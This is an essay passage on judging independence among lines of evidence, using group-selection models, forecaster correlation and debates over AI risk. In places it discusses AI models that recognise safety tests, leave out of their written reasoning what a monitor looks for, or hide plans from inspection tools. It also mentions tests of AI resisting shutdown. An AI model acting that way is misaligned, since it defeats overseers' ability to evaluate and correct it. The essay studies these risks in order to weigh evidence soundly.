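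According to *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, one defence of this advice is that any of the simplifications might have caused the result, and each new model rules some of them out as the cause. This defence works only if the simplifications are independent of one another.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes a case in which models that agreed were not independent. The models were of group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups, so that a trait may spread because groups that have it do better, even if it harms the individuals that carry it. After 1966 most leading theorists doubted that group selection mattered much in evolution. Biologists had built several mathematical models of it, and almost all implied that it would be important only under extreme conditions that are rare in nature.

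The biologist Michael Wade then tested group selection on flour beetles in the laboratory. It proved strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction under a wide range of conditions. This seemed to contradict all the existing models, so in 1978 Wade published a review of twelve of them. Most of their simplifying assumptions were different, but five kept coming up:

- A single gene controls the trait.
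- Migrants from all the groups mix at random before they found new groups.
- Groups differ in how long they last, but not in how many new groups they produce.
- Inherited differences between groups arise mainly by chance.
- Group selection and individual selection work in opposite directions.

Wimsatt writes that all five assumptions are unrealistic, and that each alone makes group selection look much weaker. If migrants mix at random, for instance, every new group resembles the average of the old ones, so selection has few differences between groups to act on. The assumption about how long groups last leaves out differences in reproduction, which affect selection far more than differences in lifespan do.

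Every model made at least three of the five assumptions, and five models made all of them. Any two of the twelve models therefore shared at least one assumption. Wimsatt calls this kind of agreement pseudorobustness.

Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so their wishes don't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames research habits. Biologists were used to explaining a system through its parts, and they thought of a group as a collection of individuals rather than a unit that could itself reproduce. His explanation is plausible but harder to check than the list of assumptions, since he infers the habits largely from the errors.

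Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, credits Wade's criticism with starting a burst of theoretical and experimental research on selection above the level of the individual, though biologists and philosophers kept arguing about it. The beetle experiments showed that the twelve models were much weaker evidence against group selection than twelve independent results would have been, but they didn't show that group selection is common in nature.

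### What independence requires

People naturally call two lines of evidence independent if they use different materials, instruments and theories. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence. The philosopher Ian Hacking used this idea to defend trust in microscopes, arguing that we can believe what different kinds of microscope all show because they work by unrelated physical processes. Ontic independence is fairly easy to check for, and the mesosome evidence and the 1944 DNA evidence both lack it.

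Stegenga and Menon argue that ontic independence isn't enough. In their example, half of the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% and 40% of the others. Each clue alone raises the chance of a La Jolla murderer from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the chance to 33%. Examining the laboratory methods wouldn't reveal this, because a hair test and a blood test have almost nothing in common.

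They admit the example is contrived, but something similar could happen with AI. It is reassuring if a company monitors the reasoning its model writes out. It may also be reassuring if the company trains the model never to write down harmful plans. But together the two measures may be worse than either alone, because the training could teach the model to leave out what the monitor is looking for.

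The first section's condition rules out such cases. It requires that, once we know whether the conclusion is true, learning one line gives us no information about the other. The philosopher Elliott Sober has studied this condition for effects of a common cause. If two effects are connected only by the cause we want to learn about, and each supports the claim that the cause is present, then both together support it more than either does alone. This may not hold if the effects have another cause in common, such as a contaminated sample.

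As Stegenga and Menon acknowledge, people can seldom tell whether the condition holds. The half that assumes the conclusion is false is harder to satisfy, because a conclusion can usually be false in several ways. Suppose we want to know whether an AI model has good aims, and models with good aims pass every safety test. Among models with bad aims, half recognise tests and always pass, and the other half are careless and pass 20% of the time. A model with bad aims therefore has a 60% chance of passing one test, so one pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If the tests were independent, ten passes would have a ratio of about 165. The real ratio is just under 2, because ten passes almost rule out the careless models but can't distinguish good models from bad ones that recognise tests.

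The philosopher Branden Fitelson defined independence in 2001 by how much support a line gives. Two lines of evidence are independent with regard to a hypothesis if each would support it to the same degree whether or not we already knew the other. With c for the degree of support, H for the hypothesis, and E₁ and E₂ for the two lines:

c(H, E₁ | E₂) = c(H, E₁) and c(H, E₂ | E₁) = c(H, E₂)

In the safety-test example, the first pass raises an undecided person's estimate that the aims are good from 50% to 62.5%, but a tenth pass hardly changes it. The passes therefore aren't independent by this definition either.

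Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks that all these definitions of independence miss why scientists vary their experiments. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, and at first thought this might be peculiar to the large, cylindrical grains of one plant. He tried pollen from other plants, and those grains moved too. To test whether a life force was responsible, he tried powdered minerals, which also moved. The experiments were so similar that an error in one would probably have affected the others, so they fail most definitions of independence. They were still useful because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open.

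Schupbach therefore asks which rival explanations a new line of evidence could rule out. The favoured hypothesis should lead us to expect the result we got, and at least one surviving rival should lead us to expect a different one. The rival needn't contradict the hypothesis. For example, the liquid and a life force could both have moved the pollen, but anyone who accepted one explanation would no longer need the other.

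This approach has some support among philosophers who study models. Winsberg (2021), in *What does robustness teach us in climate science*, thinks an explanatory account is the best way to understand varied evidence about the climate. *The epistemic value of independent lies* argues that probabilistic independence can't satisfactorily justify relying on agreement between models. Schupbach's requirement also fits Wade's case well. The obvious rival explanation was that the shared assumptions produced the result. A thirteenth model with the same assumptions could not have ruled that out, but an experiment on beetles could.

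### When repeating the same source helps

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that varied evidence isn't always better than more of the same. In the model described in the first section, they treated each source's reliability as known. In the later work, they allowed for doubt about whether a source was reliable at all, and assumed that an unreliable source answers at random.

Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable. If it is reliable, it always gives the right answer. If it isn't, it gives a yes 10% of the time, whatever the truth. Two yeses from two separate instruments have a combined likelihood ratio of about 12, but two yeses from one instrument have a ratio of 26. An unreliable instrument would give two yeses only 1% of the time, so the second yes is good evidence that the instrument is reliable.

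In 2013 the philosopher François Claveau replied that unreliable sources are often biased instead of random. Suppose an unreliable instrument is stuck on one answer, with a 10% chance that the answer is yes. A second yes from the same instrument then adds nothing, and the ratio stays at 3.5, while a yes from each of two separate instruments still gives about 12, so varied evidence is better again. But Claveau also found that when sources are partly independent, greater independence doesn't always mean greater support, so the usual rule still has exceptions.

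Claveau's assumption usually fits the AI debate better, because someone who is wrong about AI risk will probably lean the same way each time rather than give random answers. Five interviews with the same expert therefore provide little more evidence than one. Bovens and Hartmann's result is more relevant to sources such as a faulty measuring device, whose errors may well be random.

These accounts suit different jobs:

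| Job | Account to use | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible links between lines | Ontic independence | Do they use the same data, instrument or theory? |
| Deciding whether to multiply likelihood ratios | Conditional independence | If we knew the truth, would one line still help us predict the other? |
| Deciding how much weight to give one more line | Fitelson's definition | Would it change my mind as much if I had heard the others first? |
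| Choosing what to investigate next | Schupbach's requirement | Which remaining explanation could it rule out? |
| Deciding whether to ask the same source again | Bovens and Hartmann's model, with Claveau's correction | If the source is unreliable, would its errors vary or all go the same way? |

Schupbach's question is probably the most useful one for comparing the optimistic case with the case for concern, because people can answer it without numbers. Arguments must still be conditionally independent before their likelihood ratios can be multiplied.

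### A table of lines and premises

Applying these accounts requires writing down each case in the same form. A simple table can do this, with one row for each line of evidence. Each row records the observation, who made it, the premises the line needs, and what would remain of the line if each premise failed. The example below uses invented evidence about the claim that a certain AI model has no harmful aims.

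| Line | Observation | Who made it | Premises needed | What remains if each premise fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Very few complaints in millions of conversations | Users; the company counted | (a) The model behaves the same when it thinks people are watching; (b) users notice harm and report it | Without a, almost nothing; without b, evidence against obvious harm only |
| Company tests | Testers could not provoke harmful behaviour | The company's staff | (a) as above; (c) the tests cover the situations that matter | Without a, almost nothing; without c, evidence about the tested situations only |
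| Outside tests | Same result, with different tests | A separate organisation | (a) and (c) as above | As for the company's tests |
| Inspection | No sign of a hidden plan in the model's inner workings | University researchers | (d) Their tools would detect such a plan | Without d, nothing |
| Expert opinion | Nine out of ten experts call the model safe | Experts who read the four reports above | (a), (c) and (d) | Without any one of them, whatever the experts know from elsewhere |

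As in an argument map, a shared premise needs the same wording in every row, and the table should include unstated premises. The column for who made the observation should also include who funded the work and what the people involved had read beforehand, if known.

Some lines are theoretical arguments with no observation behind them. The table should say so and name the person who made the argument. An argument with an empty observation cell can still have value, but it depends entirely on its premises.

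### The premise-removal test

The premise-removal test uses the last two columns. It has four steps:

1. Choose a premise and suppose that it is false, along with anything that follows only from it.
2. Go through every line and decide whether it keeps all of its weight, some of it or none.
3. Put the lines that lose most of their weight into one group.
4. Restore the premise and repeat the test with the next one.

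In the example, removing premise (a) leaves almost nothing of the evidence from ordinary use, the company's tests or the outside tests, and the expert opinion loses much of its weight. The inspection still counts, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves in front of people. Removing premise (d) eliminates the evidence from inspection and weakens the expert opinion, but doesn't affect the other three. The table's five rows therefore amount to roughly two separate arguments, one from behaviour and one from inspection.

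Wimsatt describes the same process for scientific theories. When an assumption fails, the damage spreads to everything that depends on it but stops at any claim with independent support. He thinks this may be why scientific theories can contain contradictions without collapsing.

The test's result can depend on how the case is written. Wimsatt quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's point that when part of a theory proves false, one set of axioms for the theory may lose only one axiom while another set collapses completely. The test is therefore worth repeating on a second version of the case, preferably one written by someone else.

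Removing premises one at a time can also miss a conclusion's dependence on several of them together, as the group selection models show. Seven of the twelve models left out one or two of the five assumptions, and nearly all of the twelve still led to the same conclusion, that group selection is weak. A biologist who dropped one assumption at a time could easily have concluded that none of them mattered, because the rest would usually have kept group selection weak.

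The remedy is to remove related premises together as well as separately. Two premises are related if they come from the same habit of thought, or if one fact would make both of them false. In the example, a very capable model might be able to recognise tests and hide its plans from inspection tools. Premises (a) and (d) would then both be false, and the two arguments that looked separate would lose most of their support.

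### Looking for one rival explanation

The premise-removal test only covers premises that somebody has written down. A second test is to assume that the conclusion is false but every observation in the table is accurate, and then look for the simplest single explanation for them all.

For the invented model, one such explanation is that it has bad aims and is good at appearing harmless. For the twelve group selection models, it was that the modellers had all made simplifications that biased the results in the same direction. The 1944 critics' explanation was that a trace of protein caused the effect. For a list of arguments by one author, the explanation is often that the author left out all the opposing arguments.

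The next step is to ask whether any result in the table would have been different if the story were true. If the model is good at appearing harmless, both sets of tests and ordinary use would have looked the same as if it were harmless. Only the inspection might have differed, and only if the tools are good enough. More tests of the same kind would therefore add little compared with better inspection tools or tests that the model can't recognise.

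A rival explanation deserves attention in proportion to how probable it is. People can always invent one that fits all the evidence, such as a conspiracy among all the testers, and its only merit may be that nobody can rule it out. Asking the other side for one is a good safeguard, since theirs is usually better. Whoever proposes it should also say what evidence would count against it. Otherwise either side can explain away any result it dislikes, with worried people calling good results concealment and optimists blaming bad ones on badly designed tests.

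### Tracing sources back

The last test is to trace each argument's citations back to an observation, a calculation or somebody's personal judgement. This finds links that aren't visible in the arguments themselves. If two arguments lead back to the same source, they depend on each other at least partly, however different they looked. The sceptic in the previous section, who became more worried because of METR's finding and then again because superforecasters were worried, would find that both reasons lead back to METR.

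*Combining partially independent belief functions* (Chebbah, Martin and Ben Yaghlane, 2015) defines two sources as independent if they don't communicate and they hold different bodies of evidence. Two doctors who have never met can therefore still not be independent, because they may share the same background knowledge. Hardly any two AI researchers are fully independent by this standard, so it is more useful for finding possible overlap than for rejecting sources.

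Chebbah and colleagues also propose using the opinions themselves to estimate how independent their sources are, for example by comparing two doctors' diagnoses of the same patients. This requires many opinions on the same questions. Correlated answers can mislead because two good doctors will agree about most patients simply by being right, so it is more informative to check whether they make the same mistakes.

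Nobody can compare people's mistakes about an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the practical alternative is to ask experts what persuaded them. If an expert names an argument that is already in the table, her opinion should be recorded beside that argument as a judgement of its quality. If she mentions something new, such as unpublished experiments, it should have its own row. Many experts won't remember exactly where their views came from, so it is safer to treat their opinions as partly dependent.

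Tracing citations won't reveal selection, so readers also need to ask what would have happened if the result had been the opposite. If a company would never have released a bad test result, its good one is weak evidence. Researchers can reduce the problem by announcing a study before they know the result, and readers can then look for announced studies that never appeared.

### How much a shared premise matters

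Stegenga and Menon doubt that two lines of evidence ever rely on completely different background theories. The harm from sharing a theory is proportional to the doubt about it, so scientists can safely ignore the overlap when they are almost certain of the theory, as with the wave theory of light.

The five observations in the first section show this. Each had a likelihood ratio of 3, and together they took an undecided person to 99.6%. Now suppose that all five need the same premise and are worthless without it. If p is the probability that she gives the premise after hearing them, her estimate should be

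p × 99.6% + (1 − p) × 50%

If p is 99%, she ends up at 99.1%, so the shared premise lowers her confidence by half a percentage point. If p is 60%, she ends up at about 80%, a drop of almost 20 points. The drop is proportional to her doubt about the premise, which is forty times as large in the second case.

The test should therefore begin with seriously doubtful premises that many lines of argument depend on. Premises that nobody doubts can wait, even if many lines need them, and so can doubtful premises that support only one minor line.

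People who argue for a case are poor judges of how doubtful its shared premises are, as the premises missing from Cottier and Shah's diagram suggest. Optimists probably make the same mistake, for instance by assuming that governments will react sensibly to warnings. When the two sides disagree about a shared premise, the analyst should do the calculation twice, once with each side's probability for that premise.

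## Counting dependent evidence without overcounting it

The premise-removal test sorts arguments into groups that stand or fall together, and a short calculation shows how much each group is worth.

### Four arguments that share a premise

In this invented example, an optimist observes that AI systems behave well in ordinary use, in their developers' tests, in outside tests, and in staged situations where misbehaving would benefit them. The arguments from all four observations depend on the premise that systems behave the same way whether or not they think people are watching. That premise has a 60% chance of being true, whether or not the optimist's conclusion is true.

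When the premise is true, each observation has a probability of 0.8 if the optimist is right and 0.2 if she is wrong, independently of the others. When the premise is false, a system with bad aims looks just like one with good aims, so each observation has a probability of 0.8 either way.

Someone who takes the premise for granted will give each observation a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Four such ratios multiply to 256, which raises an undecided person's probability from 50% to 99.6%.

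Now include the doubt about the premise. If the optimist is right, the chance of n good observations is 0.8ⁿ. If she is wrong, it is 0.6 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ. Dividing the first expression by the second gives

likelihood ratio = 1 / (0.6 × 0.25ⁿ + 0.4)

One observation gives a ratio of 1.82, two give 2.29, three give 2.44 and four give 2.49. However many she adds, the ratio never reaches 2.5 (1/0.4). If she is wrong, there is a 40% chance that bad systems look exactly like good ones, and more observations of their behaviour can't rule that out.

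The total is higher if the four arguments rely on different premises. The table assumes that the premises are equally doubtful and unrelated.

| Four arguments | Combined ratio | Undecided person ends at |
|---|---|---|
| All on one premise | 2.49 | 71% |
| Two pairs, each pair on its own premise | 5.22 | 84% |
| Each on its own premise | 10.93 | 92% |
| Nobody doubts any premise | 256 | 99.6% |

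If the optimist has four arguments that rest on one premise, a fifth argument from that premise multiplies her ratio by less than 1.01, while an argument from a new premise multiplies it by 1.82.

The four observations should also make her less sure of the premise. They are about twice as likely if the premise is false, because bad systems would then pass too, so its probability falls from 60% to 43%. The previous section's formula for a shared premise uses this updated probability. If she mistakenly used 60%, her final estimate would be about 80% instead of 71%.

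The same numbers apply to a worried person who cites four tests in which AI systems resisted being switched off, if all four arguments depend on the premise that misbehaviour in artificial tests predicts misbehaviour in real use. Her arguments also have a combined ratio of 2.49, but in favour of catastrophe.

### What the evidence would look like if the premise were false

The ceiling of 2.5 comes from assuming that the evidence would look just as good if the premise were false. If a false premise instead gives each observation a 0.5 probability of being good, whether or not the optimist is right, there is no ceiling. Four good results then have a likelihood ratio of 10.4, enough to take an undecided person to 91%. They are also evidence for the premise, raising its probability from 60% to 83%. Bovens and Hartmann's unreliable instrument, which answers at random, works in the same way.

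We therefore need to know how a shared premise might be wrong, as well as how doubtful it is. Poorly designed tests would probably give mixed results, so a long run of passes is some evidence that the tests are good. But if systems can recognise tests, we would see a long run of passes anyway.

The calculation also changes if the premise itself bears on the conclusion. Suppose the probability that systems behave consistently is 90% if the optimist is right and 30% if she is wrong. Someone who thinks she is equally likely to be right or wrong would still give the premise a probability of 60%. But the formula now needs 0.3 in place of 0.6 and 0.7 in place of 0.4, so four observations have a combined ratio of only 1.43, which raises the probability that she is right from 50% to 59%. The 90% doesn't appear in the formula because, if she is right, each observation is equally probable with or without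 the premise.

If researchers proved that systems do behave consistently, the proof would have a ratio of 90/30, or 3. Together with the four observations, the total would be 3 × 256 = 768. Crediting the proof to each argument would count it four times and give 12 × 12 × 12 × 12, or about 20,700. If researchers proved the opposite, the four observations would be worthless and the odds would fall to 1:7, a probability of 12.5%, because inconsistent behaviour is seven times as probable if she is wrong.

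### More than two possible outcomes

So far we have considered only two possibilities, that the optimist is right or that the optimist is wrong. But people often compare several outcomes, such as the five kinds of future in the AI Safety Camp tree, and the usual method can then give wrong results without anyone noticing. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, examined computer programs that compared each hypothesis in turn with its denial and multiplied the likelihood ratios. The programs assumed that the pieces of evidence were independent both if the hypothesis was true and if it was false.

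Johnson proved that when exactly one of three or more hypotheses is true, these assumptions allow at most one piece of evidence to change the probability of any given hypothesis. If several pieces of evidence change the probability of the same hypothesis, the person using the method has contradicted their own assumptions.

His example of two instruments measuring one quantity shows why evidence is often dependent when a hypothesis is false. Suppose two thermometers with unrelated errors measure a patient's temperature. If we know the temperature is 39°C, one reading doesn't help us predict the other. If we know only that it isn't 39°C, a reading of 37°C on one makes a reading near 37°C on the other much more probable.

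The remedy is to calculate the probability of all the evidence together under each specific outcome, multiply it by that outcome's starting probability, and scale the results so they add up to 1. The optimist's example already does this by splitting "she is wrong" into one version where the premise is true and one where it is false. The observations are independent within each version, but not when the two versions are combined.

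### Twenty forecasters who count as two

Opinions need a different discount, because people usually overlap by degrees instead of sharing one premise that is either true or false. The statistician Leslie Kish developed the standard formula for surveys in which people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers, and in 1985 Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler applied the same reasoning to experts and other sources of information. If n forecasters are equally good and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

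n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If each forecaster's error has variance σ², the average of n forecasts has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of m independent forecasts has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

| Number of forecasters | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
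| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.5, twenty forecasters are worth about 1.9, and even a million are worth less than two. If the 11 sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had errors correlated at 0.5, they would count as about 1.8 independent opinions, and so would the 11 concerned participants. (The organisers chose both groups, so their sizes are no evidence about who is right.)

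If the errors follow a bell curve, the effective number of sources can replace the actual number in the likelihood calculation. Twenty independent forecasters who each provide a likelihood ratio of 3 would have a combined ratio of about 3.5 billion. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 1.9 independent forecasters, and the combined ratio is 3 to the power of 1.9, or about 8.

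The best way to estimate r is from a record of forecasters' errors on questions that already have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's questions about events by 2030 could eventually supply such a record, but forecasters whose errors are unrelated on short-term questions may still share a mistake about the whole century.

Without a record, one can ask forecasters where their opinions came from. Suppose each forecaster averages one report that everybody has read with one piece of private evidence, and all of this evidence is equally good. If a share w of each opinion comes from the report, the correlation between any two errors is

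r = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

Relying on the report for a quarter of one's opinion gives r = 0.1, relying on it for half gives 0.5, and relying on it for three-quarters gives 0.9. People probably can't say exactly how much a report influenced them, but rough answers like "about a quarter" and "mostly" lead to very different discounts.

It's even better to collect the private evidence itself. Each opinion gives equal weight to the report and one piece of private evidence, so twenty of them, worth 1.9 independent opinions, are worth about 3.8 independent pieces of evidence. Someone who knows what the report says can subtract its share from each opinion and recover all twenty pieces of private evidence, for a total of 21 with the report. Asking people what they know that isn't in the report can therefore be more useful than asking a hundred more people for their conclusions.

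If nobody can estimate r, one can do the calculation with a low and a high value. For the twenty forecasters with a ratio of 3, correlations of 0.2 and 0.8 take an undecided person to 99% and 80% respectively. The exact value of r hardly matters if a conclusion holds at both ends; otherwise, the result should be given as a range. Zero is a poor default for r, since most people who write about AI risk have read many of the same things.

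### How people count repeated evidence

The arithmetic would matter less if people discounted overlapping evidence by instinct. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports a test of this at the University of Bonn. Participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate guesses. Four computers, A to D, produced independent estimates. One group saw all four. The other group saw A's estimate and the averages of A with B, A with C, and A with D. They knew how the averages worked and had to calculate some examples before they could start. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the other three from the averages.

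In one round the true number was 10 and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best guess was their average, 7.75. The group with averages saw computer A's estimate of 12, then the average of that estimate with each of the others, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those four numbers gives 9.88, which is higher than 7.75 because all four include A's 12. The median guess was 8 among people who saw the separate estimates and 9.1 among those who saw the averages.

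Enke and Zimmermann measured how far each person moved from the best guess (0) towards the guess that ignores the overlap (1). In their main experiment, with 47 people in each group, the median was 0.68 for people shown the averages and 0.05 for people shown the separate estimates. Most people were close to 0 or 1, so they tended either to notice the overlap and correct for it or to miss it almost completely. The mistake cost the average participant about €2.70, nearly half of what people earned for accuracy.

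Tripling the rewards made people take longer but didn't reduce the neglect, while simplifying the problem did. With only two computers and one average, the neglect disappeared, although the average was then itself the right answer. With two computers but four messages instead of two, much of the neglect came back, even though the arithmetic was no harder. The neglect also shrank when participants did some rounds with separate estimates and some with averages, which drew their attention to the difference. People could do the arithmetic but often didn't notice that they needed to.

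The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In a version where people could start as soon as they had finished reading the instructions, the median was only 0.24. The participants were mostly students, and the kind of overlap they worked with is rare in real arguments. But real overlap is usually harder to spot, and readers don't get an exact description of it.

Participants guessed too high when the shared estimate was high and too low when it was low. Similarly, ignoring the overlap between sources in the AI debate would make optimists too optimistic and worried people too worried, depending on which sources they keep encountering.

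*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) studied a more familiar situation, in which several articles quote the same expert. Each of its five experiments had 240 participants in three groups. In the first experiment, one group read four articles saying that Japan's economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one article disagreeing. Another group read the same articles, but all four positive ones cited the same expert. The last group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

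The table shows how much higher the average rating was than in the group that read one article on each side.

| Experiment | Four different sources | One source, four times |
|---|---|---|
| News about Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| Economy news, naming the sources before rating | 14 points | 11 points |
| Economy news, only people who had said that different sources are more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
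| Report of a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

In the first four experiments, repeating one source was almost as persuasive as citing four. Participants remembered the sources well, so forgetting doesn't explain the effect. Readers might reasonably infer that an expert quoted by four journalists is a good one, but that inference is harder to justify for students writing essays.

In the fourth experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that articles with different sources would be more believable, yet repetition still swayed them. This evidence is weaker because the 6-point gap in that row might be a real discount that the experiment was too small to confirm.

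The bear is the exception, since people seem to understand that four reports of one sighting are still one sighting. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that nobody can check directly. Claims about long-term AI risk are much more like claims about the Japanese economy than reports of a bear, so readers of this debate should expect to make the mistake.

### Help from software

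People mostly fail to notice the overlap, so a method that makes them draw it should help. BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) is an online system that guides small groups through building a Bayesian network. In a Delphi process, members answer separately, see one another's answers, then revise their own. The American government funded BARD as part of a programme to improve intelligence analysis.

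In 2020 Korb, Nyberg and colleagues published a trial in which they randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 BARD teams of six to nine people or to a group of 58 who worked alone with ordinary office software. Over five weeks everyone worked on three problems designed to lead people into errors of probabilistic reasoning. The teams scored 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations higher than the people working alone, depending on the problem.

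These differences are very large, but the trial compared teams using BARD with individuals not using it, so some of the gain probably came from working together. An earlier trial found a gain of about 0.8 for individuals using the network software, which suggests that drawing the network helps by itself. BARD's developers also wrote the problems, which had correct answers that followed from the stated facts. A group of AI experts can use a network to see that two arguments rest on one premise, but they still have to judge how probable the premise is. Once members have seen one another's answers, their final estimates are no longer independent, so the group's result should count as a single opinion.

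### How language models count repeated evidence

People increasingly ask language models to weigh long lists of arguments, and the models make different mistakes. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave nine models arithmetic problems along with messages proposing an answer, supposedly from a calculator or a user. They measured how much each message changed the model's log odds of the proposed answer relative to the correct one.

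If two independent sources propose the same answer, their effects on this scale should add, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios. In the models, the combined effect of two messages fell short of the sum by 39% to 71% of the first message's effect, the opposite of what Enke and Zimmermann found in people. This happened because each new message made the models give less weight to what they had believed before, including what they had learned from the previous message, and not because they checked whether the sources were independent. Later messages therefore also counted for more than earlier ones.

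The models largely ignored exact repetition. When Kawada and Kellis showed them the same wrong calculator result eight times in a row, the total effect was between 18% smaller and 27% larger than after one showing, depending on the model. This is nearly right, but in the AI debate different authors usually repeat the same point in different words, which the test didn't cover. The experiment also used fairly small open models and simple sums, so stronger systems may behave differently with long arguments.

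Models also don't always act on the problems they spot. In another experiment, twelve models judged proposed solutions to logic puzzles. When offered the solutions they had judged invalid, they still adopted 93% to 100% of them. Similarly, some of Yousif and colleagues' participants knew that repetition was weaker evidence and were swayed by it anyway. Someone who uses a language model to compare the two cases should ask it only to list which arguments share a source or premise, then check the list and do the multiplication separately.

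## What the optimistic case rests on

The optimistic case draws on six lines of evidence: the slow spread of earlier technologies, the low risk estimates of skilled forecasters and some experts, the good behaviour of present AI models, flaws in the theoretical arguments for risk, limits on what AI can do, and the chance that many competing AI systems would check one another. Few, if any, supporters rely on all six. Together they are the most that optimists could claim before any discount for overlap.

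### The slow spread of earlier technologies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the historical argument in detail in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish new methods (such as language models), the products that developers build with them, and the use of those products by people and organisations. They argue that methods may improve suddenly, but products take time to develop and organisations take time to change, so they expect the effects to arrive over decades.

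Electricity is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. The economic historian Paul David showed that electric generators hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around the new machines. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

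Slow spread is reassuring because it gives people time to notice and correct failures. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that competition made American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants dangerous until regulators stepped in. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done better than Cruise and Uber, which had worse safety records. As a counterexample, Narayanan and Kapoor note that regulators have been slow to act on social media, partly because it is hard to prove which harms the product caused. Society survived the early accidents in all these industries and could learn from them, but people who worry about AI doubt that the same will be true of it.

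The historical argument also assumes that the danger comes mainly from widespread use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption but their argument about misuse doesn't, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. A misaligned system that escaped from its developer wouldn't have to wait for adoption either.

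Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for backing the defenders are also historical. For years, free programs have found software flaws at a scale no person could match, and they became core tools for defenders. But the two admit that attackers had the upper hand for a while in the internet's early days, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

Recent adoption figures fit their view fairly well. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

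These figures are weak evidence about what happens next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research that found minimal economic effects in Denmark up to early 2024, and links this finding to the "productivity J-curve", the idea that a major technology brings few overall gains until firms have spent years investing in the changes it requires. If so, early figures would be weak before a large transformation as well as before a modest one. For example, if such figures had a 95% probability when AI will spread as slowly as electricity did, and a 70% probability when it is about to spread much faster, the likelihood ratio in favor of slow spread would be less than 1.4.

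Radiology is a popular but slightly misleading example. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, a prediction he has since withdrawn. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has hired 55% more radiologists. AI spread quickly there without replacing people, so the example is good evidence about jobs but not about slow adoption.

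Critics mostly dispute the inference from past technologies to AI. A system that could adapt to each workplace, solve its own deployment problems and learn on the job might not face the barriers that delayed electricity. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, the first being that AI will spread slowly. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

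### The low estimates of forecasters

In an earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports these figures and summarises what the economist Ezra Karger learned about the reasons for the disagreement, including that sceptics tended to see change as gradual and the world as resilient.

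The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters, were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Their low estimates therefore rest partly on the historical argument, and someone who cites both electrification and the superforecasters counts some of the same reasoning twice. The collaboration also overlaps with the tournament, because the organisers chose sceptics who had given low estimates there.

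The overlap is only partial, because the sceptics' doubts about dangerous goals and about how easy it would be to kill everyone don't depend on the assumption that change will be slow.

Optimists can reply that superforecasters have earned trust through their track record, while an untested argument from history has not. But that record mostly covers events a year or two ahead. Since most things change slowly, someone who expects slow change will score well on most questions and badly on the few where change is sudden. A good score is therefore strong evidence that change is usually slow, but much weaker evidence about the exceptions.

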